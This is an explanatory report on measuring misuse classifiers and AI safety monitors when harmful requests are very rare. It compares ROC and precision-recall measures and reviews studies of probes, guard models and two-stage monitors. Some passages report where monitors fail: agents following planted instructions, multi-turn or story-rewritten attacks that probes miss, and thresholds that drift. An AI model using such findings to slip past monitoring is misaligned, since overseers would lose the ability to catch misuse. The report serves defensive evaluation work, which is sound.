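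They also calculate the expected loss from random thresholds. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, this is the share of items on the wrong side of the threshold, and their formula simplifies to ½ − π(1 − π)·AR. A higher AR reduces the loss, which they offer as part of a defence of the AUC against its critics. With harmful requests this rare, however, going from a random ranker to a perfect one would lower the error rate by only 0.001 percentage points, because a random threshold puts about half of all harmless requests in the queue however good the ranking is.

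### The full curves of classifiers A and B

The running example has so far given one point on classifier B's ROC curve, a capture rate of 20% at a false-positive rate of 0.0098%. Suppose the curve also passes through a capture rate of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and that straight lines join these points to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners. Classifier A still has only one point between the corners, so we now assume that it ranks the 40 harmful requests it misses no better than chance among the remaining requests. This replaces the earlier assumption that A's second 1,000 requests contained ten more harmful ones.

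A's curve could come from a detector that recognises one kind of harmful request very well but does not recognise the others. B's could come from a detector that recognises dangerous subjects in general but scores many harmless questions about them higher than the harmful requests.

The areas come from adding up triangles and trapezoids. A has an AUC of 0.80 and an AR of 0.60, while B has an AUC of 0.95 and an AR of 0.89. A developer who chose by either number would pick B, and reviewers would find 20 harmful requests a day instead of the 60 they would find with A.

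| Reviews a day | A's capture rate | B's capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 26% |
| 58,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90% |
| 5,000,000 | 80% | 95% |

B overtakes A at about 58,000 reviews a day and stays ahead over the remaining 99.4% of the horizontal axis. The AR is an average over the whole axis, so B's is clearly higher. A's lead within the budget of 1,000 reviews adds only 0.00004 to its AR, which is too small to show after rounding. B would be the better choice if the developer could hire enough people to read 100,000 requests a day, or pass that many to a second classifier.

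The example is invented, but the mismatch doesn't depend on unusual curves. Bemmann calculated the highest and lowest AR possible when only one point on the curve is known, to compare recent bankruptcy models with older ones whose papers gave a single pair of error rates. On a well-ordered list, the lowest possible AR is the capture rate minus the false-positive rate. One of the older models, published by Edward Altman in 1968, misclassified 2 of 33 companies that failed and 1 of 33 that survived. Its AR had to lie between 0.909 and 0.993, and the AR calculated from the individual scores, which Altman also published, was 0.987.

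The range is much wider for a small review budget. A classifier that captures 60% of harmful requests within 1,000 reviews could have an AR anywhere from 0.60 to 0.9998. Conversely, a classifier with B's AR of 0.89 could capture as much as 89% of harmful requests within the budget, or less than 0.1%, about one every eleven days.

### Comparing periods with different base rates

The AR is more useful for measuring how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless items in general, especially when prevalence changes. If the number of harmful requests doubled while total traffic and the review budget stayed the same, precision would roughly double even if the classifier had not improved, but the AR would not change. The Basel Committee accepts direct comparisons of the AUC between bank portfolios with different shares of defaulters, and Bemmann recommends rank-based measures such as the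 AR for comparing studies. A developer can estimate the AR from a test set with an artificially high share of harmful requests. Engelmann and colleagues give formulas for its confidence interval.

These comparisons assume that only the proportions change. As Tasche explains, the AR depends on how the scores are distributed among defaulters and among non-defaulters, and either distribution can shift. Bemmann found that the usual one-year AR of Moody's ratings from 1983 to 2003 tended to be lower in years with more defaults (correlation −0.49). In a simulation that kept the default probability of each grade fixed, the correlation was practically zero. A likely explanation is that companies that fail in a bad year are harder to tell apart from those that survive.

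The mix of cases can matter as much. The Basel Committee reports that ARs in practice tend to be between 0.5 and 0.8, but warns that they seem to depend strongly on the composition of the portfolio. According to Bemmann, ratings from the big agencies had an average one-year AR of about 0.85 for all rated companies, but a considerably lower one for American industrial companies alone.

In misuse detection, an automatic filter can change the mix of requests by removing the easiest cases before anyone measures the AR. Suppose the service starts blocking the 1,000 requests a day with the highest scores from classifier A. A ranks the 40 harmful requests that remain no better than chance, so its AR on the remaining traffic drops from 0.60 to 0, although A has not changed. A developer comparing the AR from two different months should therefore check whether the same filters were running in both.

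## What ROC curves show and hide when harmful requests are rare

Classifier B has an AUC of 0.95, yet a team that uses it finds only 20 of the day's 100 harmful requests. For about twenty years, many papers and textbooks have blamed such mismatches on the ROC curve, arguing that it makes classifiers look too good when positive cases are rare, and have recommended precision-recall curves instead. Since 2024, several research groups have replied that this advice rests on a misunderstanding, though they accept the arithmetic behind the complaint.

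### From false-positive rate to precision

B's ROC curve passes through a capture rate of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%. On an ordinary plot, this point is close to the top left corner, which a perfect classifier's curve would reach. But with the threshold set there, about 100,000 harmless requests a day would enter the queue along with the 90 harmful ones. Reviewers would read about 1,100 requests for each harmful one, and the team would need 100 days to review one day's queue.

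The same calculation gives the precision at any point on a ROC curve:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The denominator is the x in the formula for the capture-rate curve. When x equals the review share b, precision is the capture rate × π/b, as before.

The ratio of harmful to harmless requests in the queue is easier to work with:

harmful / harmless = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

Here π/(1 − π) is the ratio of harmful to harmless requests in all traffic, which is 1 to 99,999. TPR/FPR is how many times more likely a harmful request is than a harmless one to score above the threshold. It is 90 at B's point, but would have to be about 100,000 for half of the queue to be harmful. At that ratio, a classifier that captured 60% of harmful requests would let only 60 harmless requests a day into the queue, a false-positive rate of 0.0006%.

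When harmful requests are rare, a developer can usually raise precision more by removing false positives than by catching more harmful requests. Suppose classifier A, at a fixed threshold, flags 60 of 100 harmful requests along with 940 harmless ones, for a precision of 6%. Catching all 100 harmful requests with the same number of false positives would raise precision to 9.6%, the most it could reach without reducing false positives. Halving the false positives while still catching 60 harmful requests would raise it to 11.3%, and further cuts would raise it more.

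In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He begins with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people take the test. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and guess a much higher figure.

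Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer who probably has other duties. Even if a detector caught both intrusions, only two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine if it raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless events. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson writes that nobody would care about the alarm by then. He concludes that one should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of harmless events.

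He made his case by plotting published results for real detectors as ROC curves. He cut the horizontal axis off at 5% for the weaker detectors and at 0.01% for the stronger ones, because the relevant region would have been too small to see on a full axis. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required, and a few came close to his requirement. So an ROC curve can show a base-rate problem to someone who knows the base rate and enlarges the right part of the plot.

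### The case for precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the capture rate (recall). A perfect ranker has a precision of 100% at every capture rate, while a random ranker's precision stays at about π. The area under the curve, or AUPRC, is the average precision over all capture rates. Software usually estimates it by averaging the precision at each harmful item's place in the list. In the list of ten requests, the harmful ones are in places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, where the precision is 100%, 100%, 75%, 80% and 62.5%, so the estimate is 0.835.

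In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006), which much of the later advice cites, Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" when one class greatly outnumbers the other. They compared two algorithms on a cancer dataset with few positive cases. The ROC curves looked similar and close to perfect, but the precision-recall curves showed that both algorithms had a lot of room for improvement and that one was clearly better. Davis and Goadrich explained that with so many negative cases, a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the false-positive rate.

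Most of their paper, though, is about what the two plots have in common. For a given dataset, each point on a ROC curve corresponds to one table of counts, and therefore to one point on the precision-recall curve (except where the capture rate is zero). They proved that if one classifier's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on one plot, the same is true on the other, so the choice of plot can't change which classifier looks better unless the curves cross.

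If the curves do cross, the ranking with the higher AUC can have a much lower AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. The first had an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second had an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first put more than half of the positive cases near the top, much as classifier A does.

Precision-recall curves are also easier to draw wrongly, because their points can't be joined with straight lines as they can on a ROC plot. B captures 20% of harmful requests at a precision of 2%, and 90% at a precision of 0.09%. A straight line between those points gives a precision of about 1% at a capture rate of 55%. The correct figure is 0.11%, because halfway between the same two points on the ROC curve, the queue holds 55 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. In an extreme example from Davis and Goadrich,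 drawing a straight line raises the AUPRC from 0.031 to 0.50.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated the same classifiers on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. The ROC curves did not change. But at a point where one classifier caught half of the positive cases, it had 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. They also compared two classifiers that both had an AUC of 0.8. One ranked many positive cases at the top of the list and left others far down, while the other ranked most of them fairly high but mixed them with negatives. The precision-recall curves separated the two clearly.

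Saito and Rehmsmeier then tested five programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. On a roundworm test set with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and the highest AUPRC, 0.106. Both AUPRCs are low, although a random ranker's would be about 0.008. Saito and Rehmsmeier also found 33 genome studies that had large, unbalanced datasets and used the type of classifier they were looking for. Of these, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision-recall curves.

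### The case for keeping ROC curves

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, accept these results but interpret them differently. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 items in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at every prevalence, while its AUPRC changed greatly. In another simulation, the same point on a classifier's ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 when 10% of the items were positive and 0.39 when 1% were.

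Critics say a ROC curve hides falling precision because the curve itself stays the same. Richardson and colleagues reply that a ROC curve describes the classifier, while a precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one dataset. Anyone who knows the prevalence can still calculate precision from the ROC curve's coordinates.

Richardson and colleagues also question whether the rarity of positive cases explains why AUC and AUPRC often disagree. In a comparison of two programs that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target, the more advanced program scored slightly higher on AUC (0.89 against 0.87) and higher by a wider margin on AUPRC (0.74 against 0.65). The AUCs stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of negative cases to make the two classes equal, so the imbalance had not caused the small AUC gap, even though the gap looks like the flaw that critics describe.

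The AUC stays constant only if the new negative cases are like the old ones. When Richardson and colleagues added only negative cases that scored below every positive one, the AUC rose and the AUPRC did not change. They regard this as correct, because the classifier's task has become easier on average. A review team's task, however, is no easier. Suppose the service in the running example gained another ten million requests a day, all harmless requests to convert units, and B scored them below every harmful request. B's AUC would rise from 0.95 to 0.97, but the top 1,000 requests would be the same. A developer could raise a published AUC the same way, by filling the test set with trivial requests.

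In medicine, statisticians who work on prediction models have defended the AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). It measures how well a model separates people who have a condition from those who don't, and they see no reason to expect it to measure anything else. The AUPRC is often lower when a condition is rare, but they think this is because it measures something different, not because the AUC is too high. They add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the condition is rare or common. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in 2025.

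Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC with other measures, including one that weighs the benefits of a model's decisions against their harms. They object to the AUPRC partly because it ignores true negatives, which generally matter in medicine. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate more extensively when that risk is above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour they treat, and every patient they correctly spare counts as a benefit.

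That objection is weaker for a review queue. With a fixed budget, the number of harmful requests that reviewers find determines the number of true negatives, and the budget sets the threshold, however serious the developer considers a missed case. The ovarian example, in which the model's AUC was 0.91 and its AUPRC was 0.89, is also weak evidence about very rare cases, because 49% of the patients had malignant tumours.

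### How precision-recall curves change with the test set

The defenders' strongest practical point is that an AUPRC means little without the base rate of the test set. A random ranker's AUPRC equals the share of positive items, so it can be very low or very high. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) describe a common image benchmark where 90% of the test images count as anomalies, so random predictions get an AUPRC of about 0.90.

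Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows how to predict the change. He drew a precision-recall curve from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the precision formula to predict the curve for a tenth as many positive cases. The prediction closely matched the curve from a real sample of 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases. A developer can put the service's own π into the same formula.

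Without that step, the AUPRC can favour the wrong classifier. The table below uses the full ROC curves of classifiers A and B from the previous section. Only the share of harmful requests changes from row to row.

| Share of requests that are harmful | A's AUPRC | B's AUPRC | Random ranker's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
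| 0.001% (the service) | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |

The AUC is 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B in every row. B also has a much higher AUPRC on a test set that is half harmful, but at the service's real prevalence A's AUPRC is seven times B's. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns that classifiers' ranking, as well as their scores, can change if the test set's imbalance differs from that of the real problem. A developer who switched from the AUC to the AUPRC because harmful requests are rare, but kept a test set in which they are common, would still choose B.

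No simple correction removes the effect of prevalence from an AUPRC. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random ranker's score, dividing by it, and rescaling the result to run from random to perfect performance. The corrected figures still changed with prevalence, because how much an AUPRC changes depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. Williams describes a better approach that other researchers had already used, which is to calculate precision at the same agreed ratio of positive to negative cases for every dataset. For misuse classifiers, that ratio would have to be close to the one in real traffic.

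### How the two areas weight the same mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain why the two areas disagree. Take the score of each harmful item in turn as the threshold, find the false-positive rate there, and average over all the harmful items. They show that

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all items above the threshold)

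The formula for the AUC does not contain π, so the AUC means the same thing at every prevalence. The formula for the AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of items above the threshold. This share is tiny near the top of the list, so false positives there count for much more. In the running example, the same false-positive rate would count 10,000 times as much at a harmful request ranked 100th as at one ranked 1,000,000th.

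McDermott and colleagues consider the smallest possible correction to a ranking, swapping a harmful item with a harmless one directly above it. Every such swap raises the AUC by the same amount, but swaps nearer the top raise the AUPRC more. The researchers conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes a user most needs to correct, and that the rarity of harmful items alone is not enough to decide this.

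Changes in the AUC and AUPRC don't track changes in how many harmful requests reviewers find under a fixed budget. Suppose reviewers read the 1,000 requests a classifier ranks highest. These include 59 harmful requests, and another is in place 1,001, just below a harmless one. Swapping those two requests gives the reviewers one more harmful request and raises the AUPRC by 0.0000006. Now suppose the highest-ranked harmful request is in place 2, just below a harmless one. Swapping these two raises the AUPRC by 0.005, more than 8,000 times as much, but doesn't change what the reviewers find, because they read both anyway. Either swap raises the AUC by about a billionth.

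McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC when nobody knows how people will use a model, and when missed cases have very serious consequences, as in cancer screening. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives are the worse mistake, for example when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. A misuse queue has features of both situations, since missing a harmful request may have very serious consequences but the team can read only the top of the list. In the screening example, the threshold is likely to be low so that few cases are missed, and mistakes far down the list matter most. A team with 1,000 reviews for ten million requests is closer to the laboratory, because it can't lower its threshold however serious a miss is.

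They also warn that the AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly making whichever change most improved the overall AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and the ranking within the second group got worse under the more realistic of their procedures. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the base rates moved apart. For a misuse classifier, the groups could be kinds of harm, and the rarest kind may be the most dangerous. The capture rate at a fixed budget has the same problem, because it also counts every harmful request equally.

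Many papers claim that the AUPRC is better than the AUC for rare cases. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that did so. Of these, 167 gave no source, and 135 cited only papers that do not contain the claim. The most frequent citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves for such data but never said that the area under them was a better measure than the AUC.

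Some researchers now report both average precision and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on finding a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models because it is sensitive to the top of the list. It also reports the AUC as a summary that does not depend on the base rate.

### Which parts of the complaint are right

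Critics of ROC curves often fail to distinguish claims about the curve, the plot and the area under the curve, and only some of these claims are correct.

A ROC curve remains accurate when harmful requests are rare, because TPR and FPR stay the same when only the proportion of harmful requests changes. When Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions on datasets that ranged from 1% to 99% positive, the average AUC stayed at about 0.5, although single runs could be far from it. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) describes it as somewhat surprising, given this property, that people still recommend precision-recall curves in place of ROC curves.

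But readers can easily misread the plot, and at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 they almost certainly will. Saito and Rehmsmeier attribute the problem to readers' "intuitive but wrong interpretation" of specificity, the rate at which a classifier clears negative cases. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also calls the AUC potentially deceptive, because a low false-positive rate can still mean a great many false positives. Defenders of the curve answer that anyone can calculate precision from its coordinates, but those coordinates are hard to read when the team's whole budget covers one ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis.

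People can misread the AUC in the same way. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a study of more than 17,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19, describes a model that predicted who would need dialysis. Its AUC was 0.928, but it identified only 37.2% of the patients who did. That 37.2% is the capture rate at one threshold, and a lower threshold would probably have caught more patients, so the AUC wasn't necessarily wrong. But a hospital that saw only the AUC might have expected the model to find nearly all the patients who needed dialysis.

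A precision-recall plot is easier to read in this respect if it uses the real base rate. Precision equals the capture rate times π/b, so the points for 1,000 reviews lie on a straight line from the origin that reaches 10% precision at a capture rate of 100%. A's curve meets this line at a capture rate of 60%, and B's meets it at 20%. Both points are near the bottom of the plot, but they are far apart.

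The complaint is also right that the AUC is a poor target for a team with a fixed budget if the classifiers' ROC curves cross. If A's curve were at least as high as B's everywhere, A would capture at least as many harmful requests at every budget, and neither area could be larger for B. But the curves do cross, and the AUC averages over every possible budget, so it is higher for the classifier that is better at budgets the team will never have. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for guessing missing connections in a network, found the same problem in real data. As the true connections became rarer, the AUC agreed less with the precision of each method's top predictions.

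Replacing the AUC with the AUPRC does not fully solve this, even at the right base rate. Suppose a classifier C puts ten harmful requests in the first ten places and ranks the other 90 no better than chance. Its AUPRC is about 0.10, nearly three times A's, but reviewers with 1,000 reviews would find about 10 harmful requests instead of 60. Richardson and colleagues consider a scientist who can test 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 10%. Limiting the area is sensible in principle, but 10% is far too loose because it would include about 10,000 antibodies, a hundred times as many as the scientist can test.

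*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the full AUC and the full AUPRC for a related reason. Its aim is to find as many positive cases as possible while keeping the share of false detections below a set limit. The AUC puts no limit on that share, and the AUPRC corresponds to the reverse problem of maximizing precision at a fixed capture rate. A review team is limited instead by the number of items it can read, which neither measure takes into account.

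## How tested misuse classifiers perform at small alarm rates

A team that reads 1,000 of ten million requests a day can handle a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Researchers who test misuse classifiers often report capture rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. Converting each result into a daily queue for the running example, with 100 harmful requests among ten million, shows how it compares with what a team can read. The conversion assumes that a service's traffic resembles the test data, which makes most classifiers look better than they would in practice.

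### Capture rates at 10% and at 1%

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) collected about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user leads the agent into a harmful task step by step. In others, the agent follows a harmful instruction planted in material it reads. The rest are harmless or end in a refusal. Language models acting as monitors read each transcript as it unfolded and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 10.

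Pramod and colleagues report the capture rate with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. They avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, because it changes with prevalence. One of their best monitors, built on Google's open model Gemma 4, rated the agent's latest action given everything before it. It caught 94.3% of the harmful transcripts in the first group (AUC 0.952) and 99.7% in the second (AUC 0.985).

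For a service with ten million agent runs a day, a 10% cap on the false alarm rate allows a million false alarms a day. If 100 of the day's runs were harmful, the alerts would include 94 of them, and reviewers would need about 1,000 days to read that one day's alerts.

Some monitors couldn't meet even this cap. One that judged the intent of the tasks instead of the agent's action gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless transcripts in the second group, so it couldn't flag anything without a false-positive rate of at least 63%. At that rate, about 6.3 million harmless items in the running example would tie for the highest score.

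At a false-positive rate of 1%, capture rates can be much lower. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a request. Probes add very little compute because the model computes the activations anyway. These probes were meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the model's answer could have serious consequences. That category is broader than misuse and includes many requests for medical advice, so it is surely far more common than 1 in 100,000.

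The researchers trained their probes on text written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, rating the stakes of each item from 1 to 10. The researchers removed items rated 4 to 7 and items whose ratings were uncertain, then balanced each dataset so that half its items were high-stakes.

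The best probe had a mean AUC above 0.91, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with the ambiguous cases removed. The best language-model monitor caught 55% at that rate. In the running example, the probe would flag about 100,000 requests a day, 43 of them harmful. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

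The monitors' ranking also depended on the measure. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, had a lower mean AUC than the probes but a higher capture rate at 1%. A developer would face the same choice between them as between classifiers A and B.

The published capture rate at 1% is compatible with very different results for a team that reads only the 1,000 highest-scoring requests each day. If the 43 harmful requests in the flagged group all ranked above the harmless ones, the team would find all 43. If the scores carried no information within the flagged group, the team would find 0.43 a day on average, or about three a week.

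### Thresholds that miss their target

A developer has to set a threshold before seeing the traffic. Pramod and colleagues set their thresholds on the same harmless transcripts they used to measure false alarms, and they acknowledge that this can make the results optimistic. When they instead set the thresholds in advance on separate transcripts, their score for how often a monitor first flags a transcript at the right moment fell by about 0.12 on average for the Gemma monitors in the first group.

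In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) fixed every threshold before testing. Each threshold was chosen using a separate set of harmless cases and was strict enough to keep the false-positive rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, provided the test cases came from the same population.

The worst results came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads material containing a planted instruction. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would follow it. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 but at the 5% threshold detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely.

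Gao had decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 such cases, and therefore labels the evidence insufficient. Two more cases would probably not have improved the monitor's result much, since with none of 38 detected, a 95% confidence interval for the capture rate reaches only about 9%. A difference in units matters more. The AUC describes single attempts, while the threshold applies to cases of ten attempts each, where one false alarm is enough to count against the budget. Gao gives AUCs for whole cases for two other activation-based monitors, and both are about 0.80. Part of the gap between the AUC of 0.92 and the capture rate of zero therefore comes from this difference.

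The 10% thresholds failed differently, by producing too many false alarms. Three other monitors caught 20 to 22 of the 38 unsafe cases but also flagged 14 or 15 of 75 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 18.7% to 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 1 in 570. A service that planned for a million alerts a day would have received up to two million.

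Activation monitors did better in other tests. Gao reused inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark and combined an activation probe with a classifier based on the words in the text. The combination had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64% of high-stakes inputs at the 5% threshold, where its actual false-positive rate was 0.66%. At those rates, about 66,000 requests would be flagged, 64 of them harmful. In a test of predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, a similar combination caught 72% at an actual false-positive rate of 2.4%. Adding activations raised the capture rate by 26 percentage points in the first test and 11 in the second, but both combinations fell short of the 80% minimum Gao had set. A fourth setting had too few harmless cases to set any threshold.

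Gao also trained a refusal monitor by optimizing only for performance at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its capture rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Targeting 5% instead cut the capture rate from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't yet dependable.

The same threshold can flag different shares of messages even in two collections of ordinary chats. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes monitors whose thresholds flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS, another public collection. In the running example, the queue would grow from 100,000 requests to between 200,000 and 360,000. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors for this problem. It sets thresholds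 once on 200 curated prompts and once on prompts from real users, then measures the false-positive rate each threshold produces.

### Ordinary requests and hard negatives

One reason for such drift is that some harmless requests, called hard negatives, closely resemble harmful ones and so are much easier to mistake for them. An example is a question about how a famous data breach happened. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on hard negatives separately from false alarms on ordinary requests. Their probes are designed to detect requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

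They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They chose these weights because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary request but could accept occasionally flagging a hard negative. Another reason they give is that "true negatives are very rare", presumably a slip for true positives, since nearly all traffic is harmless. The data they used to set thresholds contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected only the final test score.

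These weights are easy to misread because they apply to rates rather than counts. In the running example, one more missed attack raises the miss rate by one percentage point, while 10,000 more false alarms raise the false-positive rate by only a tenth of a point. With weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms, these two changes count equally. Under this formula, catching one more attack therefore justifies up to 10,000 more false alarms, even though the weights seem to treat false alarms as ten times worse than misses. That could be reasonable for an automatic filter, but the review team would need ten days to read that many false alarms.

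Kramár and colleagues also published results with a weight of 1 on missed attacks, which produces stricter thresholds. The table gives the error rates on short requests for their selected probe, a variant that combines scores across the text differently, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Weight on missed attacks | False positives, ordinary requests | False positives, hard negatives | Attacks missed |
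|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 1 | 0.21% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Variant probe | 5 | 0.5% | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| Variant probe | 1 | 0.04% | 6.0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

With the stricter threshold, the variant probe would flag about 4,100 requests a day in the running example, only four times the review budget, and 79 of them would be harmful. But the ordinary requests in the test were all coding prompts, and the 0.04% false-alarm rate represents only about 13 of the 33,132 prompts, so a few unusual ones could change it noticeably.

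Hard negatives could also lengthen the review queue. Suppose that 1% of the service's harmless requests, or 100,000, were security questions like those in the test. At a false-positive rate of 6%, they would produce about 6,000 alerts, more than the other 99% of traffic, and the queue would grow to about 10,000. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how common hard negatives are.

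The mix of harmful requests matters in the same way. At its original threshold, the selected probe missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe with a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, at similar false-positive rates of 3.7% and 3.0%. The guard model caught 97.4% of harmful chat requests and the probe caught 64.7%, but the probe's catch rate for jailbreaks was 31 percentage points higher. Either could have the higher overall capture rate, depending on what users send.

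Some harmful requests that a monitor catches may matter less to reviewers because the model would have refused them anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that, in its main comparison, monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered, at every false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10%. In two results at 0.1%, a monitor caught none of the harmful requests that the model answered.

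*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows that a probe's advantage over models' own refusals can depend on which harmless prompts researchers use to set its threshold. With a threshold based on plainly worded harmless prompts, at a median false-positive rate of 1%, one probe flagged 72% and 79% of the harmful prompts that models had answered in two sets of disguised requests. The advantage disappeared when the probe and the refusals were compared at matched false-alarm rates on harmless prompts with similar rewording.

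### Two-stage classifiers

None of these studies shows a single classifier with a high capture rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A developer can get closer by screening all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute, then running a better, more compute-intensive one on the requests that look suspicious.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage system at Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of queries. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, and the second is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%).

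In experiments on the separate classifiers, the researchers set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat. In the December 2025 trial behind the 0.05% figure, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The complete system needed about one-fortieth as much computing power as an earlier design that ran a large classifier on all traffic.

With ten million requests a day, the first stage would send 550,000 to the second, which would flag 5,000. A review team could act as a third stage by reading the 1,000 with the highest final scores.

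The second classifier in such a system can have a much higher false-positive rate than a classifier working alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, classifier B passes on 90 of the 100 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose a second classifier re-ranks these and puts 72 of the 90 harmful requests in its top 1,000. The team's capture rate is then 72%, compared with 20% for B alone and 60% for A. The other 928 requests in the top 1,000 are harmless, so the second classifier's false-positive rate is 0.93% on the traffic it receives. That is close to the 1% at which McKenzie and colleagues tested their monitors.

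However, the harmless requests that reach the second classifier are all ones that B found suspicious, and many will be hard negatives. If its false-positive rate on them were 6%, like the variant Gemini probe's, about 6,000 harmless requests would score above the same threshold. The second classifier also can't catch the 10 harmful requests that B didn't pass on.

A second stage therefore helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone. They measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the false alarms differ too.

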